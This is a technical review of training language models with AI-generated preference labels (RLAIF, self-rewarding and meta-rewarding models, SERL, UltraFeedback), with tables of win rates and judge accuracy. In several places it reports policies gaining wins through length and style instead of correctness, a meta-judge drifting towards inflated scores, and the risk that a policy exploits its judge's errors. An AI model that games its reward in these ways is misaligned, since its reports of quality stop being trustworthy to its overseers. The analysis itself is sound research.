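| Result | AI labels | Human labels | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the baseline | 71% | 73% | |
| Same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% | |
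| Helpful dialogue: wins against the baseline | 63% | 64% | |
| Same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% | |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless answers | 88% | 76% | 64% |
| Same, corrected for length | 91% | 78% | 64% |

When evaluators directly compared a policy trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels, they preferred the first 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from 50%. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, compared with $0.67 for a human label.

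Summaries from the policy trained on AI labels averaged 164 characters and those from the policy trained on human labels 161, against 132 for the baseline. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a model that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rates at equal length. The AI-labelled policy's win rate against the baseline fell from 71% to 59%, and the human-labelled policy's from 73% to 61%. The correction is crude, since a longer summary may also contain more of what matters. Still, both sets of labels apparently favoured length to about the same degree, and comparing them can't reveal an error they share.

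Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences. After correcting for length, they found no meaningful improvement over the baseline with either AI or human labels, and they left the dataset out of the main results. The claim that AI labels match human ones is therefore based on three tasks where training on human labels worked.

Harmlessness is the only task on which the results clearly differed, with AI labels 12 points ahead of human labels. The gap may be due to poor human labels, which came from the Anthropic data in which a later audit by Chehbouni and colleagues found most of the chosen replies unacceptable. The measure also gives high scores to evasive answers, so a policy that replied "I can't answer that" to everything would score close to 100%.

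The AI labels did worse on all three tasks, though, by the usual test of a reward model, which is how often it picks the answer people preferred in comparisons held back from training. For summaries, reward models trained on AI labels picked that answer 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for those trained on human labels. The figures were 67.8% and 76.0% for helpfulness, and 69.7% and 72.1% for harmlessness. So a reward model can match people's choices less often and still produce a policy that people like as much, or find more harmless.

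In a smaller experiment, the team trained two summarisation policies on AI labels from different prompts. The first prompt's labels agreed with human labels 76.1% of the time, and the second's 78.0%. Evaluators preferred the second policy 59% of the time (55% after the length correction), which suggests that small gains in agreement are worthwhile. But the second policy's reward model was less accurate on held-out human comparisons, at 74.2% against 77.9% for the first. Agreement with people is useful for choosing between prompts, but it doesn't establish that the labels measure the right quality, a problem discussed in a later section.

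### A smaller judge, and a judge that scores during training

For summaries, the researchers also replaced the large judge with PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which is the same size as the policy. The resulting policy beat the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the large judge. The difference was not statistically significant, and after the length correction both policies beat the baseline 59% of the time.

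This is surprising for a judge that agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. Most of its mistakes probably came from the position of the answers, which is unrelated to their quality once the judge has seen both orders. Random errors at a rate of 37.3% would shrink each preference to about a quarter of its true strength, but tens of thousands of pairs would be enough to recover it.

In all these experiments, the reward model learned from a fixed set of answers. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like those in the set, so the reward model's scores become less trustworthy. Lee and colleagues call this staleness. Their remedy, direct RLAIF, drops the reward model. Instead, the judge scores each of the policy's answers on the ten-point scale, and that score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, is the reward. With linear rescaling, a score of 7.1 becomes about 0.36.

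With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, the direct version beat the baseline 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. It won 60% of comparisons against the policy trained with the same judge and a reward model, or 56% after correcting for length. Lee and colleagues attribute this to avoiding a reward model, which goes stale as the policy changes and loses information when it is trained to imitate the judge. But the direct version also scored answers separately instead of comparing them in pairs, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. The direct version has to call the judge for every answer the policy writes in training, which takes much more computation with a large judge.

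On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model with the same weights, so the policy improved without help from a stronger model. Work on self-rewarding language models takes this idea further.

### What equal win rates leave open

Using existing pairs made the comparison fair, because both policies learned from the same answers, but it also meant that the judge in the main experiment never labelled the policy's own answers. OpenAI's summary pairs often came from two different models, which probably made the answers easier to tell apart than two samples from one model. Only direct RLAIF tested a judge on the policy's own samples.

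An AI judge also helped select the final version of the policy trained on human labels. For each policy, the researchers shortlisted four versions with high rewards, used an off-the-shelf language model to judge how often each beat the baseline, and read about a dozen examples. This may have made the two policies more alike than the labels alone would have made them.

Even an exact tie in win rates wouldn't show that the two sets of labels reward the same things. Suppose one policy summarises posts about money better, the other summarises posts about relationships better, and evaluators see fifty of each. Each policy wins half the comparisons, even though their summaries differ in quality on every post. The labels did differ in the sample that Lee and colleagues checked, where the judge and the annotators disagreed on about three in ten helpfulness pairs.

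When the researchers read the summaries, they noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age. The policy trained on AI labels produced more run-on sentences and ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" when the post hadn't asked that. Annotators who didn't know which policy had written each summary rated 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and the researchers found no significant difference. With so few examples, they could have detected only a large difference.

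### More wins, fewer satisfactory answers

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with GPT-3.5 as the judge. GPT-3.5 was prompted to write out its reasoning and was given each pair of answers in both orders. Evaluators then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 240 Chinese prompts. A win rate measures only which answer people preferred, so the evaluators also marked each answer on its own, as satisfactory only if it was honest, harmless and helpful.

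Partway through training, the new model's win ratio was 58.13%, but the number of satisfactory answers had fallen from 151 to 140 out of 240, and it later fell to 131. The initial loss of 11 answers could be partly chance, but the average score on four standard benchmarks also dropped, from 47.26 to 39.42 over the first 360 training steps, while the reward kept rising.

Li and colleagues read the answers and found that the trained model won mostly on style. Both models gave the right total for a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, but the trained one won because it also showed the calculation. When asked for the next line of a classical poem, the trained model added a long commentary that misdescribed the poem, and its answer counted as unsatisfactory.

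The labels had favoured such elaboration whether or not it was correct. Human checkers agreed with the judge on 78% of pairs for open questions, but on only 56% for maths and 48% for multiple choice, which is no better than guessing. For maths and multiple-choice prompts, Li and colleagues then used an answer key to rank every correct answer above every wrong one, and had the judge compare only the reasoning of correct answers. Accuracy rose to 80% for maths and 82% for multiple choice. The model trained on the new labels gave 156 satisfactory answers and still had a win ratio of 56.87%, though its benchmark scores also fell with longer training.

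If Li and colleagues had measured only win rates, as Google's team did for summaries and helpfulness, the first model would have looked like a success. Their result shows that evaluators can prefer a model's answers even though fewer of those answers do what the user asked. It doesn't show that people would have labelled these pairs better, because the study had no model trained on human labels for comparison. The fix also depended on an answer key, which most requests for help don't have.

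### When the judge is better than the teacher

Li and colleagues questioned what a win measures. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) examined what produces the wins. Open chat models of the time typically learned first by imitating answers from GPT-3.5, the "teacher", and then from preferences labelled by the stronger GPT-4. Any improvement in the second stage might simply come from the switch to a stronger model.

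The researchers fine-tuned several open models on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of their prompts and used the rest for feedback from GPT-4 or Claude. Training on this feedback raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than ten points in most cases. But fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4 or Claude, without preference training, did as well or better. When the same stronger model wrote the fine-tuning answers and gave the feedback, preference training added little or nothing.

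One possible explanation is that a weak model rarely gives the judge a really good answer to choose, even if every label is correct. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a toy problem with 100 possible answers, in which a weak model sampled mostly from around the 40th percentile of quality and a teacher's answers centred on the 80th. Training on perfectly labelled pairs from the weak model improved it, but it remained worse than a model that imitated the teacher.

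In these experiments the same model labelled the preferences and judged the final test. This should have favoured preference training, but it may also have favoured models that imitate the judge's writing. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending the result to human feedback, because people find it much easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones.

The finding applies to some of Google's results better than to others. In summarisation, the judge was a much larger model and the teacher was weak. The baseline had learned from human-written Reddit summaries, and evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those originals 79% of the time. But direct RLAIF on helpful dialogue beat its baseline 66% of the time with no stronger model to learn from, so a gap between judge and teacher can't explain that gain.

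### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) used much the same data with a stronger judge in *RLTHF*. They had GPT-4o label Anthropic's dialogues and OpenAI's summary pairs, and used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the resulting policies with a fine-tuned baseline on about 4,000 test prompts per task.

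| Labels | Dialogue: wins against the baseline | Summaries: wins against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Human, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |

On summaries, AI and human labels again came out nearly equal. On dialogue, GPT-4o's labels gave no improvement over the baseline, and the cleaned human labels did much better. But the researchers had cleaned the human labels by training a reward model on the originals and reversing every label that contradicted its scores, which was a quarter of them for dialogue and a fifth for summaries. Compared with the original human labels, GPT-4o's were only 1.8 points behind on dialogue, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together in a single question, whereas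 Google's team had asked about helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

The last row suggests a more practical use of human labels. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels, then had people label pairs where the model's scores conflicted with those labels. Human labels for 6% to 7% of the data were enough to beat the full cleaned set. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped much less, reaching 52.5% on dialogue. Claude judged these results, not human evaluators.

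Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, tested how a known bias in the judge affects the trained policy. They adjusted a small judge to favour longer summaries, so that it agreed with their trusted labels only 63.1% of the time. A policy trained on 80% biased and 20% trusted labels beat reference summaries in 71.81% of comparisons, compared with 81.56% for one trained only on trusted labels.

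Google's smallest judge had almost the same agreement with human labels, 62.7%, and the policy trained with it was only slightly worse than the one trained with the large judge. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast is consistent with some errors averaging out and others adding up. Position errors can also do harm. When Xia and colleagues made a judge favour the first answer on a different task, the win rate fell from 89.91% to 83.13%.

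Their correction uses the trusted pairs to estimate the judge's error:

corrected loss = loss on AI labels − average of w × (loss with the AI label − loss with the trusted label)

The average is taken over the trusted pairs, which the judge also labels. The weight w adjusts for their answers having come from a different model. The bracket is zero when the two labels agree, and when they differ, the correction pushes the policy away from the judge's choice and towards the trusted one. For summaries, this raised the win rate from 71.81% to 74.59%, closing a modest part of the gap.

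Claude Haiku 5.5 provided the trusted labels for summaries, in place of human annotators, and also judged the results. When GPT-6 Luna judged them instead, the gap between biased and trusted labels shrank from nearly ten points to about five, so some of the apparent loss was a departure from Haiku's own preferences.

Real human labels would not have provided a fixed standard either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of human feedback and found that annotators' inconsistencies were systematic. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A judge that matched the original majority on every prompt would have matched the new majority on 81.4% of them.

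## Self-rewarding language models: one model writes and judges

In one of Google's experiments, the policy improved even though it started as the same model as the judge, which stayed frozen. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), from Meta and New York University, lets the judge and the policy change together. One model writes answers, scores them and trains on the scores, and the updated model then writes and scores again. The aim was to get past a limit of ordinary RLHF, where a reward model learns from a fixed set of human preferences and then stops learning. A judge that improves along with the policy might eventually give better feedback than those preferences could.

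### The loop, step by step

The experiment started from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model without chat training, and two training sets built from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The first set contained 3,200 prompts with highly ranked human answers. The second was for training the model to judge answers. Open Assistant includes people's rankings of several answers to each prompt but no written assessments, so the researchers had a model write an assessment and a score for each answer. They kept the 1,630 examples whose scores put the answers in the same order as people had. Fine-tuning on both sets produced the round-one model.

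From then on, each round began with new prompts, which a model wrote by imitating eight examples. In the main experiments a separate, fixed chat model did this, although the model in training could do it too. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each one out of five. Its instructions build the score up a point at a time:

- one point if the answer is relevant
- a second if it covers a substantial part of the question
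- a third if it answers the basic elements usefully
- a fourth if it is direct, well organised and clearly from an AI assistant
- a fifth if it is expert and engaging, with nothing superfluous

The model scored every answer three times, and the researchers averaged the results. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 give 4.33, so averaging can separate answers that would tie on a single whole-number score. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer, as chosen, with the lowest-scoring, as rejected, and dropped the pair if the scores were equal. DPO on 3,964 of these pairs produced the round-two model, which labelled the 6,942 pairs used for round three.

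The wording of the scale mattered a great deal. The researchers also tried an existing five-point prompt that described each score as a separate grade of quality. With that prompt, a model without judge training matched the human ranking on 26.6% of pairs, compared with 65.1% with the additive prompt.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
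| Judging accuracy (agreement with human rankings) | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Score on GSM8K, a test of school maths | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a test with 805 prompts on which GPT-4 picks the better answer. So one language model labelled the training data and another graded the result. A third, Claude 2, compared saved versions of the policy on 253 prompts to help the researchers decide when to stop training. In a small human evaluation, the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each, and also found a larger advantage in later rounds.

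The rise in judging accuracy is the more surprising result, since the later rounds contained no new examples of judging, but it is small. Learning from human rankings had already raised accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7% before the model labelled anything for itself, and the next two rounds added three points. That is about 15 of the roughly 500 pairs in the test, which had about 190 prompts with just under three ranked answers each. People wrote the answers in those pairs, and the experiment had no human labels for the model's own answers, so it could not measure how often the judge was right about them.

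Gains were smallest in maths and reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

### A longer answer or a better one

Answers more than doubled in length over the three rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the wins. AlpacaEval later added a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, reran the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and reported both the ordinary and length-controlled win rates.

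| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 16.14% | 26.09% | 27.20% | 28.44% |
| Same, corrected for length | 23.52% | 26.74% | 24.82% | 24.01% |
| Average answer length | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

In the rerun, the ordinary win rate rose by 12 points, but the length-corrected rate rose by half a point. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the method may produce a "false improvement" through length bias. On a weaker starting model, neither rate rose by even one point. The original 70-billion-parameter judge was probably better than the judges in the rerun, so the rerun doesn't show that the original gains were all due to length. But the original answers grew proportionally more than those in the rerun, and nobody corrected their win rates for length.

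Small models are also bad at using the five-point scale. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, where the judge has to give the better of two answers a higher score. With the five-point scale, average accuracy ranged from 17% to 50%. Coin tosses would get 50%, but the models often gave both answers the same score, which can't count as correct. The researchers then asked each model a yes-or-no question about the answer's quality and used the probability of "Yes" as the score:

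score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Average accuracy rose to between 60% and 78%. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because Garg and colleagues selected separate prompts for chat, code, maths and safety. When they deliberately mismatched prompts and categories, one model's accuracy fell from 77.7% to 58.4%. Results were also weakest on chat, where helpfulness matters most, with seven of the eight models right less than 65% of the time.

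### Training the judge as well

The original loop trains the model to write, and any improvement in its judging is a side effect. If its judging stops improving, further training will soon stop improving its answers and may lead it to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) added a third role for the same model, as a meta-judge that compares its own judgements.

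The researchers started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on the earlier team's judging examples. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose scores varied most, since the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge then compared the 11 judgements of that answer in pairs, in both orders, and picked the more accurate one. The researchers turned these picks into Elo scores and made a preference pair from the best and worst judgements. In the first two rounds, DPO trained the model on both pairs of answers and pairs of judgements.

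Wu and colleagues also changed how they chose the preference pairs, to stop answers from growing longer. They treated all answers near the top score as equally good and took the shortest as the chosen answer. The longest answer near the bottom score became the rejected one. A setting, ρ, defines "near" as a share of the gap between the best and worst scores. If the scores for a prompt run from 3.2 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.4, every answer scoring at least 4.16 is in the top group, so a short answer with 4.2 beats a long one with 4.8. Wu and colleagues set ρ to 0 in the first round and raised it to 0.4 by the fourth. By then, they were ignoring much of the information in the judge's scores to keep its length bias out of the data.

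The table compares this method with ordinary self-rewarding, also with length control. All figures are percentages.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-corrected wins, self-rewarding | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
| Length-corrected wins, with meta-judge | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |
| Judge's agreement with people, self-rewarding | 63.20 | 63.04 | 64.14 | 60.23 | 61.48 |
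| Judge's agreement with people, with meta-judge | 63.20 | 57.73 | 66.64 | 63.35 | 62.96 |

Both policies improved considerably while average length stayed close to 2,000 characters, so these results are much better evidence for self-rewarding than the uncorrected win rates. The meta-judge added about four points by the last round.

The judge's agreement with people peaked in round two and then fell back to where it had started. Wu and colleagues suggest it fell because the human-written test answers had become too unlike the model's own. On answers from the original Llama model, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 51.5% to 57.4% of pairs. But GPT-4 also decided the wins, so some of the measured improvement could be a move towards GPT-4's preferences. A policy may also improve a good deal even if its judge doesn't, as the results with Google's smallest judge suggested.

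The meta-judge soon became more biased. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time one round later. When the scores were equal, the rate at which it chose the first judgement rose from 48% to 88%. The judge learned from these verdicts to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. Wu and colleagues stopped training the judge after two rounds. A meta-judge with the same weights as the judge can correct careless judgements, but it provides no independent standard for what a score of four or five should mean.

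### Two verdicts from the same weights

Zhou and colleagues looked for a way to recognise bad labels without asking the model to assess its own judgements. A model trained with DPO can label a pair of answers either by judging them through a prompt or by comparing their implied rewards. An answer's implied reward is high when training has made that answer more probable. In a self-rewarding run on Mistral 7B, the two methods gave conflicting labels for 48% to 52% of pairs.

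If two verdicts are right with probabilities a and b, and their errors are independent, they conflict on a share a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) of pairs. Two verdicts that are each right 80% of the time would conflict on 32%. The rate reaches 50% only when at least one of them is no better than a coin toss, and on RewardBench the prompted judge was right only about half the time. The conflict was just as common on pairs the model had already trained on. On those pairs, the implied reward mostly reproduces the labels from the previous round, so the judge was unreliable, reversing about half its own labels one round later.

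Self-Consistent Internal Rewards starts with unlabelled pairs. At each training step, the model judges a pair both ways, and the pair is used for DPO only if the two verdicts agree. An extra loss brings the two probabilities closer when at least one is above 0.7. The researchers also average the prompted judge's output over two prompts and both answer orders, and subtract a length penalty.

The length-corrected win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 22.06% to 35.02%, whereas ordinary self-rewarding had barely raised it. The weaker model's win rate rose from 10.81% to 24.92%, while a strong reward model trained on outside preference data raised it only to 15.91%. The consistency requirement accounts for only part of these gains. In the last round, the weaker model gained 6.4 points, and leaving out either the additional loss or the selection of pairs reduced that gain by a little over two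 points.

Agreement between the two verdicts is useful evidence only if they can be wrong separately. Suppose each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 52% of pairs and are right on 69% of those, so discarding the rest improves the labels. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair and are still right on only 60%. Both verdicts come from the same model, so they could share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, that the filter would miss. On RewardBench, however, the labels on which both verdicts agreed were more accurate than either verdict alone, which is some evidence that the errors are not all shared. For the stronger model, these labels also became more accurate with each round.

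### Rewarding a judge for agreeing with itself

The more recent *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) drops the five-point scale and the human judging examples. Qwen3-8B writes four answers to each prompt and compares all six possible pairs four times each, with the order of the two answers swapped in half of the comparisons. An answer's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins. Each verdict also earns a reward of +1 if the answer it chose ranks above the other overall, and −1 if that answer ranks below. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on both rewards.

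To limit length bias, a comparison counts only if the two answers are within 20% of each other in length, and the winner gets more credit if it is the shorter one. Without this rule, summaries grew from a stable length of about 600 tokens to more than 1,000 within a few rounds.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Length-corrected wins on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|
| None | 52.37% |
| Self-rewarding, without human judging examples | 51.29% |
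| Meta-rewarding, without human judging examples | 54.73% |
| SERL | 59.90% |
| SERL without the reward for consistent verdicts | 54.50% |
| SERL without swapping the order of answers | 54.01% |

Ordinary self-rewarding did not improve Qwen3-8B once the researchers removed the human-ranked seed data. The model was already strong at chat, which may leave less to gain, but the result also suggests that those 1,630 examples were important to the results of the original experiment.

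Rewarding consistent verdicts improved results by more than five points, but the reward measures only reliability. A judge that always chose the answer with more bullet points would produce a perfectly consistent ranking and earn the full reward for every verdict. The method works if the model's judgement is roughly sound and its errors are mostly random, because training for consistency removes those random errors. If the judgement is systematically biased, the training makes the bias more consistent.

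GPT-4o compared the summaries and stories, with no human evaluation. Ou and colleagues checked its judgments of the summaries against those of GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model. The judgments were similar, which shows that the two evaluators are interchangeable, but not that either measures quality accurately.

### Where the improvement could come from

A model that trains on its own answers and its own judgments of them seems to have no source of improvement. Under the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can't add information about whatever the data came from. And if the model knew which answers were better, it would presumably have written those in the first place.

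Part of the explanation is that most of these loops rely on outside input. The original judge was trained on people's rankings, Claude 2 helped decide when to stop, and Wu and colleagues adjusted the length control by hand from round to round. The judge's instructions also come from outside the loop. But SERL still improved without most of this input.

Another part may be that judging is easier to learn than writing. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* examines the related question of why it helps to train a reward model on human preferences and then train the policy against it, when DPO can use the same preferences directly. In one experiment, GPT-4o preferred the summaries of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO to human-written ones 49.7% of the time. The researchers then fitted a reward model to the same preferences, had it rank 25 new samples per prompt, and used DPO on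 the best and worst. This reached 56.1% from the same starting point as ordinary DPO, and 59.3% when applied after ordinary DPO. Neither run used new human data.

The paper favours the explanation that a simple rule for recognising a good summary takes less data to learn than a policy for writing one. Once a reward model has learned the rule, training needs to search only among policies that score well under it. This creates no new information, but it makes better use of limited data. It also explains how a policy can learn from a judge no larger than itself. However, the judge in the experiment had learned from human preferences, so the paper doesn't explain how a model could supply sound preferences of its own.

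### Values as directions

*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) proposes the latent value hypothesis as an explanation. According to this hypothesis, a model learning to predict internet text encounters many arguments about what is harmful or decent, and its internal representations come to encode these distinctions. The model makes little use of them in ordinary writing, because predicting the next word depends mostly on other things. Asking it which answer is less harmful makes it use them, and training on its verdicts connects them to what it writes.

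Young turns this into a linear model. As a network processes a prompt x and an answer y, it computes a long list of numbers, the representation h(x, y). One can think of such a list as a point in a space with many dimensions, and of a quality such as safety as a direction in that space. The dot product ⟨h, v⟩, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, measures how far h extends in the direction v. The model has three assumptions:

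- The true safety of an answer is ⟨h, v\*⟩ plus noise, where v\* is the direction of true safety.
- The log-probability of an answer under the starting policy is ⟨h, w⟩ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The generation direction w describes what the policy tends to write.
- With a constitution c, the judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(⟨h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂), v_c⟩), where v_c is the direction that the constitution activates.

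The last formula is the Bradley–Terry model with ⟨h, v_c⟩ as the reward. Since the best policy under DPO adds reward / β to each answer's log-probability, training replaces the generation direction w with

w + λv_c, where λ = 1/β

Young gives a two-dimensional example in which true safety is v\* = (1, 0). The policy's direction, w = (0.1, 0.995), has length 1 and an alignment of 0.10 with true safety, on a scale from −1 to 1. A good constitution activates v_c = (0.95, 0.31). With λ = 1, the new direction is (1.05, 1.305). Its length is 1.675, so its alignment with true safety is 1.05 / 1.675 = 0.63, up from 0.10. A bad constitution that activates (−0.8, 0.6) gives a new direction of (−0.7, 1.595) and an alignment of −0.40.

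The same sum shows what repeated rounds would do if the constitution went on activating the same direction, since each round adds v_c again.

| Rounds | Alignment, good constitution | Alignment, bad constitution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.63 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.78 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.84 | −0.64 |
| Limit | 0.95 | −0.80 |

The gains shrink from round to round, as they often do in practice, and the policy ends up pointing in the judge's direction. Young warns that in a real model this direction could drift as training changes the representations.

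For small λ, Young derives the change in the policy's average safety:

change in safety ≈ λ⟨Σv_c, v\*⟩

Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations, which records how features vary together across the policy's answers. If all features vary equally and independently, training improves safety whenever v_c and v\* point less than 90 degrees apart, so even an inaccurate judge can help.

This can fail when the features are correlated. Suppose the first dimension is safety, the second is detail, and the judge's direction is (0.5, 0.87), so it rewards both. If more detailed answers tend to be less safe, with a correlation of −0.8 and a variance of 1 for each feature, the change in safety is proportional to 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.87, or about −0.2. The judge would make the policy less safe even though it rewards safety, because choosing detailed answers means choosing unsafe ones more often.

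The model also implies a limit on how well any constitution can perform. Let ρ² be the share of the variation in true safety that the representations capture (this ρ is unrelated to the one used for length control). When the noise is Gaussian, even the best possible constitution falls short of a perfect judge by at least (1 − ρ)σ_S / √π, where σ_S is the standard deviation of true safety. For example, if a perfect judge picks the safer of two answers, its picks are on average 0.56 standard deviations safer than a random answer. With ρ at 0.8, the best constitution achieves 0.45. More labels can't close this gap, so Young recommends spending on a larger judge before more preference pairs.

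### What the argument assumes

To explain why judging draws on more knowledge of values than writing does, Young relies mainly on the assumption that a constitution designed to prompt the model about values activates a direction almost identical to v\*. If it does, self-training improves the policy. But this takes for granted that a judge's verdicts about harm track actual harm, which an evaluation of AI feedback has to establish. Young concedes that nothing guarantees that the direction reflects true values "rather than a proxy satisfying the prompt", and that the theory can't predict from a constitution's text which direction it will activate.

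Young argues that constitutions like the bad one in the example exist because pretraining data include antisocial as well as prosocial text, and that they need not look malicious. A principle about authenticity or "not being preachy" might activate a direction that conflicts with safety. Anthropic's researchers thought that their principles against preachy answers had improved the policy, and Young presents no evidence that they did harm, but finding out requires testing the trained policy.

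Young runs no new experiments and relies on earlier findings, which fit the argument less well than Young suggests. One finding is that a single direction controls refusals in many chat models and is present before any safety training. This is good evidence that models represent refusal in a simple way, but refusing is not the same as being safe, as Anthropic's evasive early models showed.

Young also reads Google's comparison of judges of different sizes as showing that alignment quality drops by 4% with a medium judge and by another 11% with a small one. Those figures match the drops in the judges' agreement with human annotators, but the policies trained with the largest and smallest judges summarised about equally well. The comparison therefore supports the claim that larger models judge better, but not the claim that a judge's size limits how good the policies trained with it can get.

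The theory also applies only to qualities where more is always better. Level of detail, formality and assertiveness each have a right amount, and Young shows that no single direction can improve every answer on such qualities. Adding detail, for example, helps when an answer is too brief and hurts when it is already too long. Much of helpfulness works this way, so the theory fits harmlessness better. But the self-rewarding experiments mainly tested general chat quality, and Yuan and colleagues left safety evaluation to later work.

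### A guarantee of confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for the method. They replace the prompted judge with a much simpler reward, the log-probability that the current model gives an answer:

r(x, y) = log π(y | x)

An answer now scores well if the model was already likely to write it. For example, a model might give the only two possible answers to a prompt probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With β = 1, the best policy squares each probability and rescales, which gives the first answer a probability of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. A second round raises it to 0.84 and a third to 0.96. The calculation does not depend on the quality of either answer.

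The main theorem concerns how often the model remains unsure of its own favourite answer after T rounds with n pairs each. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which that answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2) ]

Here κ₀ is the average of 1 / (probability of the favourite answer) before training, so it is large when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The constant c is the lowest probability of a favourite answer across all prompts and rounds, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite and the next most likely answer. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and Fu and colleagues take this to explain how self-rewarding overcomes a poor start.

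Any number of rounds can at most halve the bound, which is less than the formula suggests. Since c covers every round, including the start, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first, and the first doesn't shrink with more rounds.

More importantly, the bound doesn't measure whether an answer is helpful, safe or correct. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference" and first make the model consistent with itself. They describe the later rounds as efficient learning, but the theorem measures only how much probability the model puts on its most likely answer. It also leaves out the original method's distinguishing feature, a written rubric that lets the judge rank an unlikely answer above a likely one.

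Ou and colleagues compared SERL with RLSC, a confidence-based method that had improved results in maths, where the answer a model is most confident of is often correct. On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B's length-corrected win rate was 52.37% before RLSC training and 52.11% after. GPT-4o chose SERL's summaries over RLSC's 86% of the time.

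## From UltraFeedback to Olmo 3: judge labels in openly documented training recipes

In the self-rewarding experiments, one model both wrote the answers and judged them. Many open chat models have instead learned from answers that a pool of models wrote and a strong outside model labelled. Some of their developers publish the prompts, answers and labels, so other researchers can check the labels or repeat the training with different ones. One line of such recipes starts with UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, and runs through the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models to Olmo 3, which the institute released in late 2025.

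### Four answers, four scores

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* from 63,967 prompts. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each one write an answer. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models. It included several sizes of the same model series so that good and bad answers would appear in the same style, and a reward model couldn't just learn to recognise the style of the best model.

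GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the answer expresses uncertainty where the model lacks knowledge) and helpfulness. The prompt defined each score and included all four answers, to keep the scoring consistent. GPT-4 also had to give a reason for each score. Each answer's average score determines its rank, and the preference pairs come from this ranking.

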